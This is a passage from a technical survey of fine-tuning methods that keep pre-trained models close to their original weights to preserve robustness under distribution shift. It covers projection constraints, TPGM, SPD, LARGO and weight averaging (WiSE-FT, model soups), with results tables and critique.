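L2-SP penalises distance from the pre-trained weights but sets no maximum. In a linear model with a convex loss this makes no difference, because every penalty strength corresponds to some maximum distance. Gouk and colleagues argue that this equivalence does not hold in deep networks. It requires the penalised loss to have stopped falling, but people usually stop fine-tuning when accuracy levels off, which can happen much earlier.

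They enforce a limit by projection instead. If an update takes a layer's weights W further than a radius γ from their pre-trained values W₀, the projection shrinks the change until the distance equals γ:

W ← W₀ + (W − W₀) / max(1, ‖W − W₀‖ / γ).

With γ = 1, a layer that has moved by 4 keeps a quarter of its change, and a layer that has moved by 0.5 keeps all of it.

Gouk and colleagues also used the MARS norm to limit the total absolute change in the weights going into any one unit. The projection rescales the change in each row of the weight matrix separately. If a row has changed by (3, 1) and the limit is 2, the total change is 4, so the projection halves it to (1.5, 0.5). The nearest allowed point is (2, 0), but the algorithm for finding such points runs poorly on graphics processors, and simple rescaling also satisfies the limit.

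They tested both kinds of distance, as a penalty and as a projection, on a ResNet-101 pre-trained on ImageNet. Average accuracy over seven image datasets was 71.4% without any regularisation, and otherwise as follows:

| | Euclidean distance | MARS distance |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 77.1 | 73.7 |
| Projection | 79.8 | 80.9 |

Projection did better than a penalty with both norms. The MARS norm did slightly better than the other norm under projection but clearly worse as a penalty, so the choice of norm seems to matter less than the hard limit. Many layers ended training exactly at their limit under the MARS projection, which confirms that it was restricting them. A radius that was too small led to underfitting, and one that was too large led to overfitting. All of these tests used in-distribution data.

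Gouk and colleagues used a single radius for all pre-trained layers to keep their methods comparable with L2-SP, and this also made tuning more reliable. They suggested that separate radii could be useful, for example to give the early layers more freedom when adapting a photograph classifier to paintings of the same classes.

### Learning a radius for each layer

Choosing separate radii by hand is impractical. CLIP's ViT-B has 154 groups of trainable weights, so even two candidate radii per group would give more than 10⁴⁵ combinations. Tian, Dai and colleagues, in *Trainable Projected Gradient Method for Robust Fine-tuning*, learn the radii during fine-tuning instead. Their method, TPGM, repeats three steps:

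1. An ordinary optimiser step changes the weights to reduce the loss on the training data.
2. With the weights frozen, gradient descent changes the radii to reduce the projected model's loss on held-out validation data.
3. Each group of weights moves back inside its new radius if it lies outside.

TPGM chooses the radii using validation data because the training loss is usually lowest with no limit on how far the weights move. The validation data come from the same distribution as the training data, so any OOD improvement comes from radii chosen without OOD examples.

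The theoretical argument for TPGM concerns a linear model, y = θᵀx. Let θ be a solution that fits the training data, θ* the true weights, and θ₀ + s(θ − θ₀) the projected model, where s between 0 and 1 is the share of the movement that the projection keeps. Each test input has a part that lies in the span of the training inputs, with average length τ, and a part outside it, with average length τ⊥. Then

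expected error ≤ (1 − s)·ε·τ + (ε + s‖θ − θ₀‖)·τ⊥,

where ε = ‖θ₀ − θ*‖ measures how far the pre-trained weights are from the truth. If they are already good, ε is small, there is little to gain from moving, and a small s gives the lower bound. Tian, Dai and colleagues expect ε to be smaller in the lower layers, which learn general features such as edges, and larger in the more specialised upper layers.

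This is only a loose motivation. The bound is linear in s, so it is always lowest at s = 0 or s = 1 and doesn't show why an intermediate radius would be best. Plain gradient descent on this model also changes the weights only in directions within the span of the training inputs. These changes cause no error on the part of an input outside that span, so the second term overstates the error.

Tian, Dai and colleagues tested TPGM with two CLIP models. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on either all or 10% of the DomainNet photographs and tested it on sketches, paintings, infographics and clip art. They fine-tuned a ViT-B on ImageNet and averaged its OOD accuracy over ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

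| Method | DomainNet ID | DomainNet OOD | 10% of DomainNet, ID | 10% of DomainNet, OOD | ImageNet ID | ImageNet OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 80.9 | 34.2 | 57.4 | 19.1 | 84.2 | 40.6 |
| L2-SP | 82.1 | 38.3 | 61.4 | 23.0 | 84.1 | 40.4 |
| One MARS radius for all layers | 77.2 | 28.2 | 52.5 | 16.3 | – | – |
| LP-FT | 80.8 | 36.8 | 64.1 | 23.6 | 83.5 | 40.2 |
| TPGM | 83.6 | 39.7 | 73.2 | 30.4 | 84.2 | 48.6 |

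TPGM had the best OOD accuracy in all three settings without losing ID accuracy. The simpler L2-SP raised OOD accuracy by 4.1 points with the ResNet-50 and all of the data, compared with 5.5 points for TPGM. With the ViT-B on ImageNet, neither L2-SP nor LP-FT helped. Tian, Dai and colleagues suspect that both methods work poorly with the usual training recipe for transformers, but they did not test this.

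A single MARS radius reduced OOD accuracy by 6 points on DomainNet, although this method had done best in Gouk and colleagues' ID tests. Tian, Dai and colleagues found it very sensitive to tuning. When they started from a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet without labels, the differences between methods almost disappeared, with L2-SP, the single radius, LP-FT and TPGM all scoring between 36.2% and 36.9% OOD, against 34.5% for ordinary fine-tuning. With 10% of the data, a much simpler method came close to TPGM. Training only CLIP's batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the signals between other layers, gave 71.0% ID and 30.0% OOD.

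In the ImageNet experiment, TPGM projected the weights only once, after training. This amounts to averaging the fine-tuned and original weights, with a separate mixing ratio for each group of weights.

The radii that TPGM learned were smallest in the layers near the input and largest near the output. In the CLIP ResNet-50, most of the movement was in the final pooling layer. With less training data, the radii shrank throughout the network. This agrees with Plested and colleagues' result that the lower layers could stay close to θ₀ without hurting performance. It doesn't contradict Gouk and colleagues' suggestion about paintings, because both of these models were fine-tuned on photographs, which CLIP already represented well. A new visual style could require more change in the early layers.

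Fast Trainable Projection (FTP), by Tian, Smith and colleagues, learns a radius for each layer with less computation than TPGM. Tian, Huang and Kira (2024), in *Rethinking Weight Decay for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models*, write that FTP needs a second optimiser with its own settings, and that the limits it learns can be too tight, with no intuitive way to loosen them.

### Selective Projection Decay

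Tian, Huang and Kira's alternative, Selective Projection Decay (SPD), goes back to L2-SP and makes the pull towards θ₀ conditional. With the Adam optimiser, they implement L2-SP by taking an ordinary step to θ̃_t and then moving back a small fraction of the way to the start:

θ_t = θ̃_t − λη(θ̃_t − θ₀),

where η is the learning rate. This happens in every layer at every step. SPD decides separately for each layer, as follows:

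1. Compute the gradient g_t of the training loss at the current weights θ_{t−1}.
2. Take an ordinary Adam step, θ̃_t = θ_{t−1} − η m_t/√v_t.
3. Compute c_t = −g_tᵀ(θ_{t−1} − θ₀).
4. If c_t is zero or positive, accept the step, so that θ_t = θ̃_t.
5. If c_t is negative, compute the layer's distance from θ₀ before the step, γ_{t−1} = ‖θ_{t−1} − θ₀‖, and after it, γ_t = ‖θ̃_t − θ₀‖. The deviation ratio is r_t = max(0, γ_t − γ_{t−1}) / γ_t, and the new weights are θ_t = θ̃_t − λr_t(θ̃_t − θ₀).

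The vector −g_t points downhill on the training loss, and θ_{t−1} − θ₀ is the layer's total movement so far. If c_t is positive, moving further in the same overall direction would reduce the loss, and if it is negative, moving back towards θ₀ would. Even when c_t is negative, Adam can still move the layer further from θ₀, because its momentum term m_t averages over earlier gradients.

The deviation ratio is the share of the layer's distance from θ₀ that the latest step added. If the step brought the layer closer, the ratio is zero and SPD does nothing.

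For example, suppose a layer has two weights, which started at (0, 0) and are now at (3, 4), a distance of 5. The gradient is (1, 1), so c_t = −7. Momentum nevertheless takes the weights to (3.6, 4.8), a distance of 6, so r_t = 1/6. With λ = 1, SPD moves them back to (3, 4), which cancels the increase in distance. With λ = 2, it moves them to (2.4, 3.2), a distance of 4, which is closer to θ₀ than before the step. If the gradient had been (−1, −1), c_t would have been 7 and SPD would have left the weights at (3.6, 4.8).

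The condition comes from asking whether a stronger penalty would have helped. After an L2-SP step, the derivative of the training loss with respect to λ is

∂L(θ_t)/∂λ = −η g_{t+1}ᵀ(θ̃_t − θ₀).

If this is negative, a larger λ would have given a lower loss. SPD uses only the sign. The test depends only on the fine-tuning data, so it gives no information about other distributions. SPD can help OOD accuracy only if the layers that the task does not consistently move away from their pre-trained weights are also the layers where those weights matter under a shift.

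Early in training, θ_{t−1} − θ₀ consists of only a few steps, so the test means something slightly different. After one step, the sign of c_t shows whether two successive gradients agree. The sign tends to be negative when random differences between batches outweigh the average gradient, so at this stage SPD holds back the layers with the noisiest gradients.

### Six DomainNet styles

Tian, Huang and Kira fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B on each of DomainNet's six styles in turn and tested it on the other five.

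| Fine-tuned on | AdamW: ID / OOD / distance | L2-SP: ID / OOD / distance | SPD: ID / OOD / distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 84.8 / 39.3 / 1.53 | 82.3 / 37.3 / 0.70 | 87.1 / 45.9 / 0.51 |
| Clipart | 79.9 / 36.4 / 0.83 | 79.7 / 36.5 / 0.70 | 81.4 / 41.4 / 0.40 |
| Painting | 74.9 / 35.5 / 0.81 | 73.5 / 33.6 / 0.67 | 77.8 / 39.6 / 0.38 |
| Sketch | 72.3 / 34.3 / 0.95 | 71.1 / 35.8 / 0.67 | 74.0 / 39.4 / 0.40 |
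| Quickdraw | 68.7 / 5.1 / 1.72 | 62.2 / 5.6 / 0.77 | 66.8 / 16.7 / 0.58 |
| Infograph | 52.7 / 34.5 / 0.85 | 53.3 / 34.9 / 0.70 | 56.4 / 40.8 / 0.36 |

(The paper prints 36.9 for SPD's OOD average on Painting, but its five separate accuracies average 39.6.)

SPD had the highest OOD accuracy and stayed closest to the pre-trained weights in all six runs. Its mean OOD accuracy was 37.3%, against 30.9% for AdamW. L2-SP also reduced the distance in every run, by more than half on Real and Quickdraw, but its mean OOD accuracy was 30.6%, no better than AdamW's, and it lost 2 points on Real.

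SPD also raised ID accuracy in five of the six runs, so some of its OOD gain may reflect a better fit to the task. A better fit can't explain the gain in the Quickdraw run, where ID accuracy fell by 2 points while OOD accuracy more than tripled, though only to 16.7%. Quickdraw consists of very rough line drawings, and all three methods also did badly on it after training on other styles. Tian, Huang and Kira infer that CLIP saw few such images in pre-training.

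### The same distance with different accuracy

They then fine-tuned on Clipart with a range of penalty strengths, in shorter runs, and averaged OOD accuracy over Real, Sketch, Quickdraw and Painting. These are some of the results:

| Method and strength λ | Distance | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.59 | 79.9 | 41.3 |
| L2-SP, 0.0006 | 0.39 | 79.3 | 41.8 |
| L2-SP, 0.001 | 0.34 | 78.9 | 41.1 |
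| L2-SP, 0.01 | 0.14 | 69.7 | 37.2 |
| L2-SP, 0.1 | 0.03 | 27.3 | 14.9 |
| SPD, 0.7 | 0.44 | 80.0 | 42.7 |
| SPD, 1.5 | 0.34 | 80.7 | 45.3 |
| SPD, 2.1 | 0.31 | 81.2 | 45.7 |

With SPD, OOD accuracy rose almost steadily as the distance from the pre-trained weights shrank (correlation −0.96). With L2-SP, OOD accuracy stayed level until the distance had fallen by about 40%, then collapsed along with ID accuracy.

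At a distance of 0.34 from the pre-trained weights, L2-SP had an OOD accuracy of 41.1% and SPD had 45.3%. So total weight distance does not determine OOD accuracy, even for models that start from the same weights and train on the same data. Strengthening SPD also changes which layers move and when, so a correlation of −0.96 within one method does not mean that distance itself is the cause.

The comparison between SPD and L2-SP suggests that it matters which layers stay close to their pre-trained weights, as well as how close they stay. Other results fit this. TPGM, which also treats layers differently, did better than L2-SP, and freezing a vision transformer's first layer alone recovered more than 4 points of OOD accuracy under SGD. But the comparison doesn't isolate the choice of layers, because SPD also applies its pull only at certain steps, and the pull's strength depends on r_t instead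 of the learning rate. A version of SPD with the same ratio but without the test on c_t would help separate these effects.

The head may also complicate the comparison between SPD and L2-SP. At a distance of only 0.03 from θ₀, a CLIP model with its caption head should still recognise clip art about as well as zero-shot CLIP, which is presumably far better than 27%. More likely, the head started from new weights and the penalty kept it from learning. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the head a separate, fixed penalty, and Boursier and Flammarion also found that L2-SP worked much worse when it included the head. SPD would not constrain a new head as long as the gradient kept pushing it in a consistent direction. This may explain some of SPD's advantage over strong L2-SP, though probably less of its advantage at moderate strengths, where L2-SP's ID accuracy was still close to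 79%.

### ImageNet

The next experiment fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B on ImageNet. SAM, one of the comparison methods, is an optimiser that favours flat regions of the loss. The methods in the last two rows average the fine-tuned weights with the original ones.

| Method | ImageNet | V2 | A | R | Sketch | Average of the four shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 67.7 | 61.4 | 30.6 | 56.8 | 45.5 | 48.6 |
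| Fine-tuning | 83.7 | 73.8 | 21.4 | 43.1 | 45.5 | 46.0 |
| Linear probing | 78.3 | 67.7 | 26.5 | 52.6 | 48.3 | 48.8 |
| LP-FT | 83.0 | 73.0 | 21.1 | 44.7 | 47.6 | 46.6 |
| L2-SP | 83.4 | 73.2 | 20.6 | 43.9 | 46.6 | 46.1 |
| SAM | 83.7 | 73.7 | 20.5 | 43.0 | 45.7 | 45.7 |
| FTP | 84.2 | 74.6 | 26.5 | 47.2 | 50.2 | 49.7 |
| SPD | 84.2 | 74.8 | 25.4 | 49.1 | 51.2 | 50.1 |
| Fine-tuning, averaged weights | 80.9 | 72.5 | 33.2 | 63.3 | 54.2 | 55.8 |
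| SPD, averaged weights | 81.7 | 73.3 | 34.4 | 63.7 | 54.6 | 56.5 |

(The paper prints averages of 47.0 for fine-tuning and 55.6 for its weight-averaged version, which don't match the separate columns.)

SPD raised OOD accuracy by about 4 points over ordinary fine-tuning with no loss of ID accuracy, but it beat FTP by only half a point. L2-SP made almost no difference, as in the TPGM experiments. SPD's average OOD accuracy was also higher than zero-shot CLIP's, because of gains on ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-Sketch. It was 8 points below the zero-shot model on ImageNet-R and 5 points below on ImageNet-A, so it prevented only part of the accuracy loss from fine-tuning on those datasets.

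The table leaves out TPGM. In the TPGM paper's ImageNet experiment, with the same kind of CLIP model, TPGM averaged 55.3% on these four test sets at an ImageNet accuracy of 84.2%. Its average was 6 points above that of its fine-tuned baseline, a somewhat larger gain than SPD's. The comparison is rough because the two baselines differ by about 3 points, which suggests different training recipes. Still, it casts doubt on the claim that SPD has replaced the more complicated methods.

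### Corrupted images

L2-SP did much better in a segmentation experiment, where the model labels every part of an image. Tian, Huang and Kira fine-tuned a small Swin transformer, pre-trained on a larger version of ImageNet, and tested it on images with added fog, blur, noise or brightness. They scored the overlap between predicted and true regions out of 100.

| Method | Clean images | Corrupted images |
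|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 66.0 | 44.0 |
| L2-SP | 73.5 | 56.7 |
| TPGM | 72.6 | 57.0 |
| FTP | 73.8 | 58.5 |
| SPD | 74.3 | 60.1 |

L2-SP gained 12.7 points on corrupted images, about four fifths of SPD's gain. It also gained more than 7 points on clean images. Ordinary fine-tuning was probably overfitting badly, so that almost any restraint helped. Adapters, which add small trainable modules to a frozen network, did about as well as L2-SP. This case is closer to what the generalisation bounds describe than to CLIP's loss of robustness on ImageNet.

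### Language models and questions about images

SPD must keep a copy of θ₀, which takes a lot of memory for large models. LoRA removes this need because its added matrix is the product of two small factors, and the weights equal θ₀ when that product is zero. With LoRA, SPD therefore pulls the factors towards zero, but only when its test on c_t is met. L2-SP and ordinary weight decay are the same under LoRA.

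Tian, Huang and Kira applied SPD to LLaMA language models on eight tests of common-sense reasoning. The 7-billion-weight model's average score rose from 74.7% to 77.8% with LoRA and by 4 to 5 points with two kinds of adapter. The 13-billion-weight model's average rose from 80.5% to 82.2%. The fine-tuning data came from the training sets of the same eight benchmarks, so these results show only that SPD can improve ID accuracy, not OOD accuracy. The scores without SPD also came from an earlier paper, while the SPD runs had an extra setting to tune.

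A test with PaliGemma, a 3-billion-weight model that answers questions about images, did include distribution shifts. The researchers fine-tuned it on the VQAv2 dataset with LoRA, then tested it on six variants of VQAv2 (near shifts) and three datasets from other sources (far shifts).

| Method | VQAv2 (ID) | Average of six near shifts | Average of three far shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 54.4 | 45.7 | 20.1 |
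| Linear probing | 78.2 | 67.4 | 30.2 |
| LP-FT | 86.0 | 73.4 | 31.2 |
| LoRA | 86.3 | 75.1 | 37.8 |
| LoRA, averaged with the original weights | 71.4 | 63.3 | 33.9 |
| LoRA with SPD | 87.4 | 75.9 | 38.9 |

SPD improved on plain LoRA by about 1 point throughout, a much smaller gain than on DomainNet. Averaging the fine-tuned weights with the original ones, the most effective method on ImageNet, lowered scores by 12 points on the near shifts and 4 points on the far ones.

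The starting model probably explains the difference. Zero-shot CLIP did better than its fine-tuned version on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, whereas zero-shot PaliGemma did far worse than its fine-tuned version on all of these datasets, so moving back towards θ₀ mostly undid useful changes from fine-tuning. Some of the near shifts are also very mild. On VQA-CP v2, for example, every method scored within half a point of its ID accuracy.

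### LARGO

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LARGO*, combine TPGM's learned limits with LoRA. LARGO rescales LoRA's product of two factors, AB, using two learned numbers per layer, γ_a and γ_b:

W = W₀ + AB · γ_a γ_b / (‖A‖ ‖B‖).

As written, this formula sets the size of the change, whereas TPGM's radius only caps it. LARGO also starts A and B from small multiples of the main directions of W₀ instead of random numbers.

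Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a small vision transformer on DomainNet photographs and on ImageNet. The out-of-distribution (OOD) columns are averages over four styles for DomainNet and four distribution shifts for ImageNet.

| Method | DomainNet ID | DomainNet OOD | ImageNet ID | ImageNet OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 73.7 | 33.4 | 76.5 | 33.7 |
| LoRA | 72.6 | 30.3 | 72.2 | 31.1 |
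| TPGM | 72.4 | 32.8 | 71.0 | 30.5 |
| FTP | 70.0 | 28.5 | 76.5 | 34.8 |
| LARGO | 72.9 | 34.3 | 76.7 | 35.0 |

LARGO improved OOD accuracy by about 4 points over plain LoRA but by only 1 point over full fine-tuning. Its main advantage over full fine-tuning may be that it trains far fewer weights, 0.42 million on DomainNet compared with 22.5 million. The special starting values do not seem essential. In one comparison on 10% of DomainNet, random starting values gave 30.9% OOD accuracy and the best special values gave 30.4%, although the order reversed with more data.

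TPGM and FTP did much worse here than in their developers' experiments. Both scored below ordinary fine-tuning on DomainNet, FTP by almost 5 points. These methods may need careful tuning, and researchers testing a rival method have less reason to tune them well. The pre-trained model may also have had little robustness to preserve. Linear probing reached only 23.6% on ImageNet, compared with 78% for CLIP ViT-B, so either the model's features were poor or the probe had not finished training.

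LARGO also improved PaliGemma's average on five shifted question-answering datasets, from 40.8% with LoRA to 42.6%, after training on a tenth of VQAv2. FTP made no difference. Weight averaging, which had lowered scores by 12 points on near shifts in the SPD paper, lowered them by less than 1 point here, perhaps because Zhang and colleagues gave the fine-tuned weights a larger share of the average.

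## Averaging the fine-tuned and original weights

Penalties and projections usually act during training. Weight interpolation leaves training as it is and changes the weights afterwards. Wortsman and colleagues call their version WiSE-FT, for "weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning". They fine-tune a zero-shot model in the ordinary way, from θ₀ to θ₁, and then average the two sets of weights, number by number:

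θ(α) = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁.

The mixing coefficient α, between 0 and 1, is the share of the fine-tuned weights θ₁ in the average θ(α), with the remainder going to the original weights θ₀. Since θ(α) − θ₀ = α(θ₁ − θ₀), averaging multiplies the fine-tuned model's distance from the original weights by α, so α = 0.5 halves it. The averaged model is a single network that takes no more compute to run than either of the two models. Trying a different α requires no further training.

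### Results with CLIP

These are the results for the large CLIP model (ViT-L/14) that lost almost 5 points under shift when Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned it on ImageNet:

| α | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | Average of the five shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero-shot) | 76.6 | 70.5 | 89.0 | 77.7 | 73.4 |
| 0.25 | 84.2 | 77.5 | 90.3 | 81.0 | 77.1 |
| 0.5 | 86.8 | 79.5 | 89.4 | 79.9 | 76.9 |
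| 0.75 | 87.0 | 78.8 | 86.1 | 75.2 | 74.1 |
| 1 (fine-tuned) | 86.2 | 76.8 | 79.8 | 65.4 | 68.6 |

At α = 0.5, accuracy under shift is 8.3 points higher than after ordinary fine-tuning and 3.5 points higher than for the zero-shot model. ImageNet accuracy also rises slightly, so the averaged model outperforms both the fine-tuned and zero-shot models on both measures. On six other image datasets, averaging raised in-distribution accuracy by between 0.7 points (CIFAR-10) and 2.8 points (textures).

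Accuracy under shift was highest at α = 0.35, and ImageNet accuracy was highest with α between 0.6 and 0.7. Choosing α by ID accuracy would therefore leave the model further from θ₀ than is best for the shifts, but would lower accuracy under shift only modestly, to about 75–76%. This is much safer than choosing a learning rate by ID accuracy.

Averaging does not always preserve ID accuracy. In Tian, Huang and Kira's comparison, it cost a smaller CLIP model nearly 3 points on ImageNet.

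### Other models and other shifts

Wortsman and colleagues repeated the experiment with three other models on ImageNet, and with CLIP on two WILDS datasets. In the table, OOD means average accuracy on the five ImageNet shifts for the first three rows, accuracy in the worst region for FMoW, and the score on new locations for iWildCam. The iWildCam scores are macro F1, which weights rare and common species equally.

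| Model or dataset | Zero-shot: ID / OOD | Fine-tuned: ID / OOD | α = 0.5: ID / OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| BASIC-L | 85.6 / 84.1 | 87.5 / 76.3 | 87.9 / 83.4 |
| ALIGN | 76.4 / 74.6 | 88.2 / 75.0 | 86.3 / 78.4 |
| Vision transformer pre-trained on JFT | 72.9 / 65.3 | 85.4 / 69.8 | 82.9 / 72.1 |
| CLIP on FMoW | 28.0 / 23.8 | 73.3 / 46.0 | 73.0 / 49.5 |
| CLIP on iWildCam | 15.1 / 15.5 | 52.1 / 39.9 | 55.8 / 46.1 |

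Averaging improved on the fine-tuned model's OOD score in every case, but α = 0.5 was not always a good choice. For BASIC-L, α = 0.2 matched the fine-tuned model's ImageNet accuracy and reached 85.0% under shift, better than zero-shot. For the JFT model, α = 0.8 kept almost all of the ImageNet accuracy (85.2%) and still reached 72.0% under shift. The stronger zero-shot model did best with a larger share of its original weights. *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (2024) also found that the best mixtures for two CLIP-type models contained very little of the fine-tuned weights.

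The WILDS results are more surprising, because averaging with zero-shot CLIP helped even though zero-shot CLIP is very poor at both tasks. *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) reports the opposite for iWildCam. Averaging at α = 0.5 made the methods worse on iWildCam, but improved every method on DomainNet, where zero-shot CLIP is strong. So it is unclear how good the starting model has to be for averaging to help.

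Averaging requires the original model to have a usable classification head for the target task. The JFT model had no ImageNet head, so Wortsman and colleagues built one by matching 973 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes to JFT classes by hand.

### Why the average is a working network

Averaging the weights of two networks trained separately from random starts normally gives a network that does no better than guessing. One reason is that different arrangements of the weights can compute the same function. For example, two hidden ReLU units with incoming weights (1, −1) and outgoing weights (1, −1) compute f(x) = relu(x) − relu(−x) = x. Swapping the units changes both pairs of weights to (−1, 1) but leaves the function the same. Averaging the two versions sets every weight to zero, so the averaged network outputs 0 for every input.

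A fine-tuned model starts from the pre-trained model's arrangement and probably keeps most of it. Linear mode connectivity means that the error stays low all along the straight line between two sets of weights. Wortsman and colleagues note that Frankle and colleagues observed this for networks that share the early part of their training, and that Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang observed it for two models fine-tuned from the same starting weights.

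WiSE-FT needs something slightly different, a good path from the pre-trained model itself to the fine-tuned one. Wortsman and colleagues found that, for every α they tried, on ImageNet and all five shifts,

Acc(θ(α)) ≥ (1 − α) · Acc(θ₀) + α · Acc(θ₁).

The right-hand side is the accuracy from picking one of the two models at random for each image, with probability α of picking the fine-tuned one. For the large CLIP model at α = 0.5, that would be 81.4% on ImageNet and 71.0% under shift, whereas averaging the weights achieved 86.8% and 76.9%.

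A low-error path between the original and fine-tuned weights explains why averaging them does no harm, but not why the middle of the path is better than both ends. Wortsman and colleagues leave open how error on ImageNet relates to error under distribution shift along the path.

### Combining two models with different errors

The case where only the head was trained is easier to analyse. The features g(x) are then the same in both models, and if W₀ and W₁ are the two heads,

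g(x)ᵀ[(1 − α)W₀ + αW₁] = (1 − α)g(x)ᵀW₀ + αg(x)ᵀW₁.

Averaging the weights is therefore the same as averaging the two models' class scores, which is an ordinary output ensemble. With the large CLIP model and α = 0.5, the averaged model still reached 75.9% accuracy under shift, compared with 73.4% for the zero-shot head and 72.6% for the trained one. Neither fine-tuning nor averaging changed the features, so the gain here can't come from undoing feature distortion.

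Ensembles help when their members make different mistakes. Wortsman and colleagues counted the images that exactly one of the two heads classified correctly. They found more such images than for two heads trained on different halves of ImageNet, both on ImageNet and under distribution shift.

The two heads also tend to be confident on different data. Wortsman and colleagues measured the margin, the gap between the highest and second-highest class scores. The trained head had larger margins on ImageNet, and the zero-shot head had larger margins under distribution shift. If the zero-shot head scores "dog" 4 points above "cat" for a sketch of a dog, and the trained head scores "cat" 1 point above "dog", their average scores "dog" 1.5 points above "cat". When the two heads disagreed, the averaged head's prediction matched the zero-shot head's more often than the trained head's on every shift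 except ImageNet-V2. On ImageNet, it matched the trained head's more often.

Averaging the scores of the zero-shot and fine-tuned models depends on the two sets of scores having comparable scales. For ALIGN, Wortsman and colleagues first rescaled the zero-shot model's scores to match its accuracy.

When fine-tuning changes every weight, the equality with an output ensemble is only approximate. If the first-order approximation from the section on weight distance holds along the whole path, then

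f(θ(α)) = f(θ₀) + αJ(θ₁ − θ₀) = (1 − α)f(θ₀) + αf(θ₁).

The two kinds of ensemble gave somewhat different results for CLIP, but both improved the trade-off between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy under distribution shift. The output ensemble takes twice as much computation because it runs both networks.

Wortsman and colleagues also tested a combination in which weight distance plays no role. They averaged the outputs of zero-shot CLIP with those of an EfficientNet that other researchers had trained separately. The EfficientNet scored 86.5% on ImageNet and 62.3% under shift. The equal mixture scored 86.2% and 75.9%, which is 2.5 points better under shift than CLIP alone. The two networks have different architectures, so their weights can't be averaged, but the gain is about as large as for head-only WiSE-FT. This is fairly strong evidence that much of the benefit comes from combining two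 predictors, and that the shorter distance from θ₀ matters less.

### Reliable and unreliable features

*Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* (2023) offers a theory of why combining the two models can outperform either one. It divides features into invariant ones, which stay informative under a distribution shift, and spurious ones, which don't. In its example, the pre-trained model uses 2 invariant and 4 spurious features, and the fine-tuned model uses 1 invariant and 6 spurious features. The fine-tuned model does better on ID data, because all features are useful there and it uses 7 to the pre-trained model's 6, but it does worse on OOD data.

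A simplified version treats each feature as one vote. Under the shift, invariant features vote for the right class and spurious ones vote at random. Misleading the fine-tuned model takes two of its six spurious features agreeing on the same wrong class, and misleading the pre-trained model takes three of its four. If the models share no features, their combination has 3 invariant and 10 spurious features, so it takes four of the ten. With 1,000 classes, the chance of this is roughly 1.5% for the fine-tuned model, 0.0004% for the pre-trained model and 0.00002% for the combination, which is therefore the most robust. With only ten classes, the combination would do worse than the pre-trained model, because chance agreement is much more common.

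The theory fits the pattern of results, but the feature counts are assumptions. Real spurious features also don't push predictions toward random classes. If snow leads both models to predict "wolf", combining them won't help.

### Averaging compared with a penalty

Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller CLIP ViT-B/16 with the penalty λ‖θ − θ₀‖² at various strengths. They also varied α to get curves of ImageNet accuracy against accuracy under shift. None of these penalties matched the best of those curves, and neither did lower learning rates or shorter training.

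The only alternative that reached the WiSE-FT curve was an exponential moving average of the weights during training, μ_t = βμ_{t−1} + (1 − β)θ_t. If the average starts at the pre-trained weights, μ₀ = θ₀, they still make up a share β^T of it after T steps. This is WiSE-FT with α = 1 − β^T, applied to an average of the weights from the training run instead of the final weights. Ten epochs on ImageNet in batches of 512 take about 25,000 steps, after which the share of θ₀ is 8% for β = 0.9999 and 78% for β = 0.99999.

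The quadratic bowl from the section on penalties makes this result rather puzzling. Suppose that the pre-trained weights are at (0, 0), the fine-tuned optimum is at (1, 1), and the training loss has curvature 10 in the first direction and 0.1 in the second. A penalty with λ = 1 and an interpolation with α = 0.646 end at the same distance from θ₀:

| | Movement in steep direction | Movement in flat direction | Distance | Training loss above the minimum |
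|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 0.909 | 0.091 | 0.914 | 0.083 |
| Interpolation | 0.646 | 0.646 | 0.914 | 0.633 |

The penalty fits the fine-tuning data much better than interpolation does. In such a quadratic model it always fits better, because it gives the lowest training loss possible at its distance from the pre-trained weights. The local curvature of the fine-tuning loss therefore can't explain why interpolation does better out of distribution. The explanation must involve the loss on other data or something the quadratic model leaves out.

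The changes that hurt OOD accuracy may lie mostly in the steep directions, where the fine-tuning data affect the weights most. Interpolation moves the weights back by the same proportion in every direction, while the penalty hardly restrains them in the steep ones. Another possible explanation is that a real penalty changes the whole course of training and may lead to a different solution. The comparison with CLIP can't distinguish between these explanations.

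*Model soups* (2022) reports that, for a given type of data augmentation, interpolation often traces nearly the same curve whatever the other fine-tuning settings. Averaging the weights of many models fine-tuned with different settings (a "soup") gave results beyond this curve, so the curve is not the best that fine-tuning can achieve. Interpolating between a soup and θ₀ improved accuracy under shift further.

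### The geometry of fine-tuned weights

In *Model Stock*, Jang, Yun and Han (2024) explain geometrically why averaging helps. They fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed, which affects the order of the training images, among other things. In each layer, the weights of all 50 models ended up almost exactly the same distance l from θ₀, and the angle ω between two models' displacements from θ₀ was nearly the same for every pair.

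Let μ be the average of a very large number of such movements. The dot product of any two movements is l² cos ω, so ‖μ‖² = l² cos ω. Every model therefore lies at the same distance from the centre, l√(1 − cos ω). Each movement is the sum of μ, which all runs share, and a random part perpendicular to μ. The models lie on a thin shell around the centre, like samples from a high-dimensional normal distribution.

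The straight line from θ₀ to one fine-tuned model passes closer to the centre than the fine-tuned model itself. The closest point is at α = cos ω. If ω is 60°, that is α = 0.5, and the distance from the centre is 0.5l instead of 0.71l. Jang and colleagues argue that WiSE-FT works for this reason. For the average of N fine-tuned models, the best share is

t = N cos ω / (1 + (N − 1) cos ω),

with the remaining 1 − t given to θ₀. With two models and the same angle, t is 0.67. One can therefore calculate a mixing ratio for each layer from the angle alone, without any validation data.

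Jang and colleagues' own measurements suggest that closeness to the centre explains only part of the OOD gain:

| Weights | Distance from centre | ImageNet | Average of the five shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
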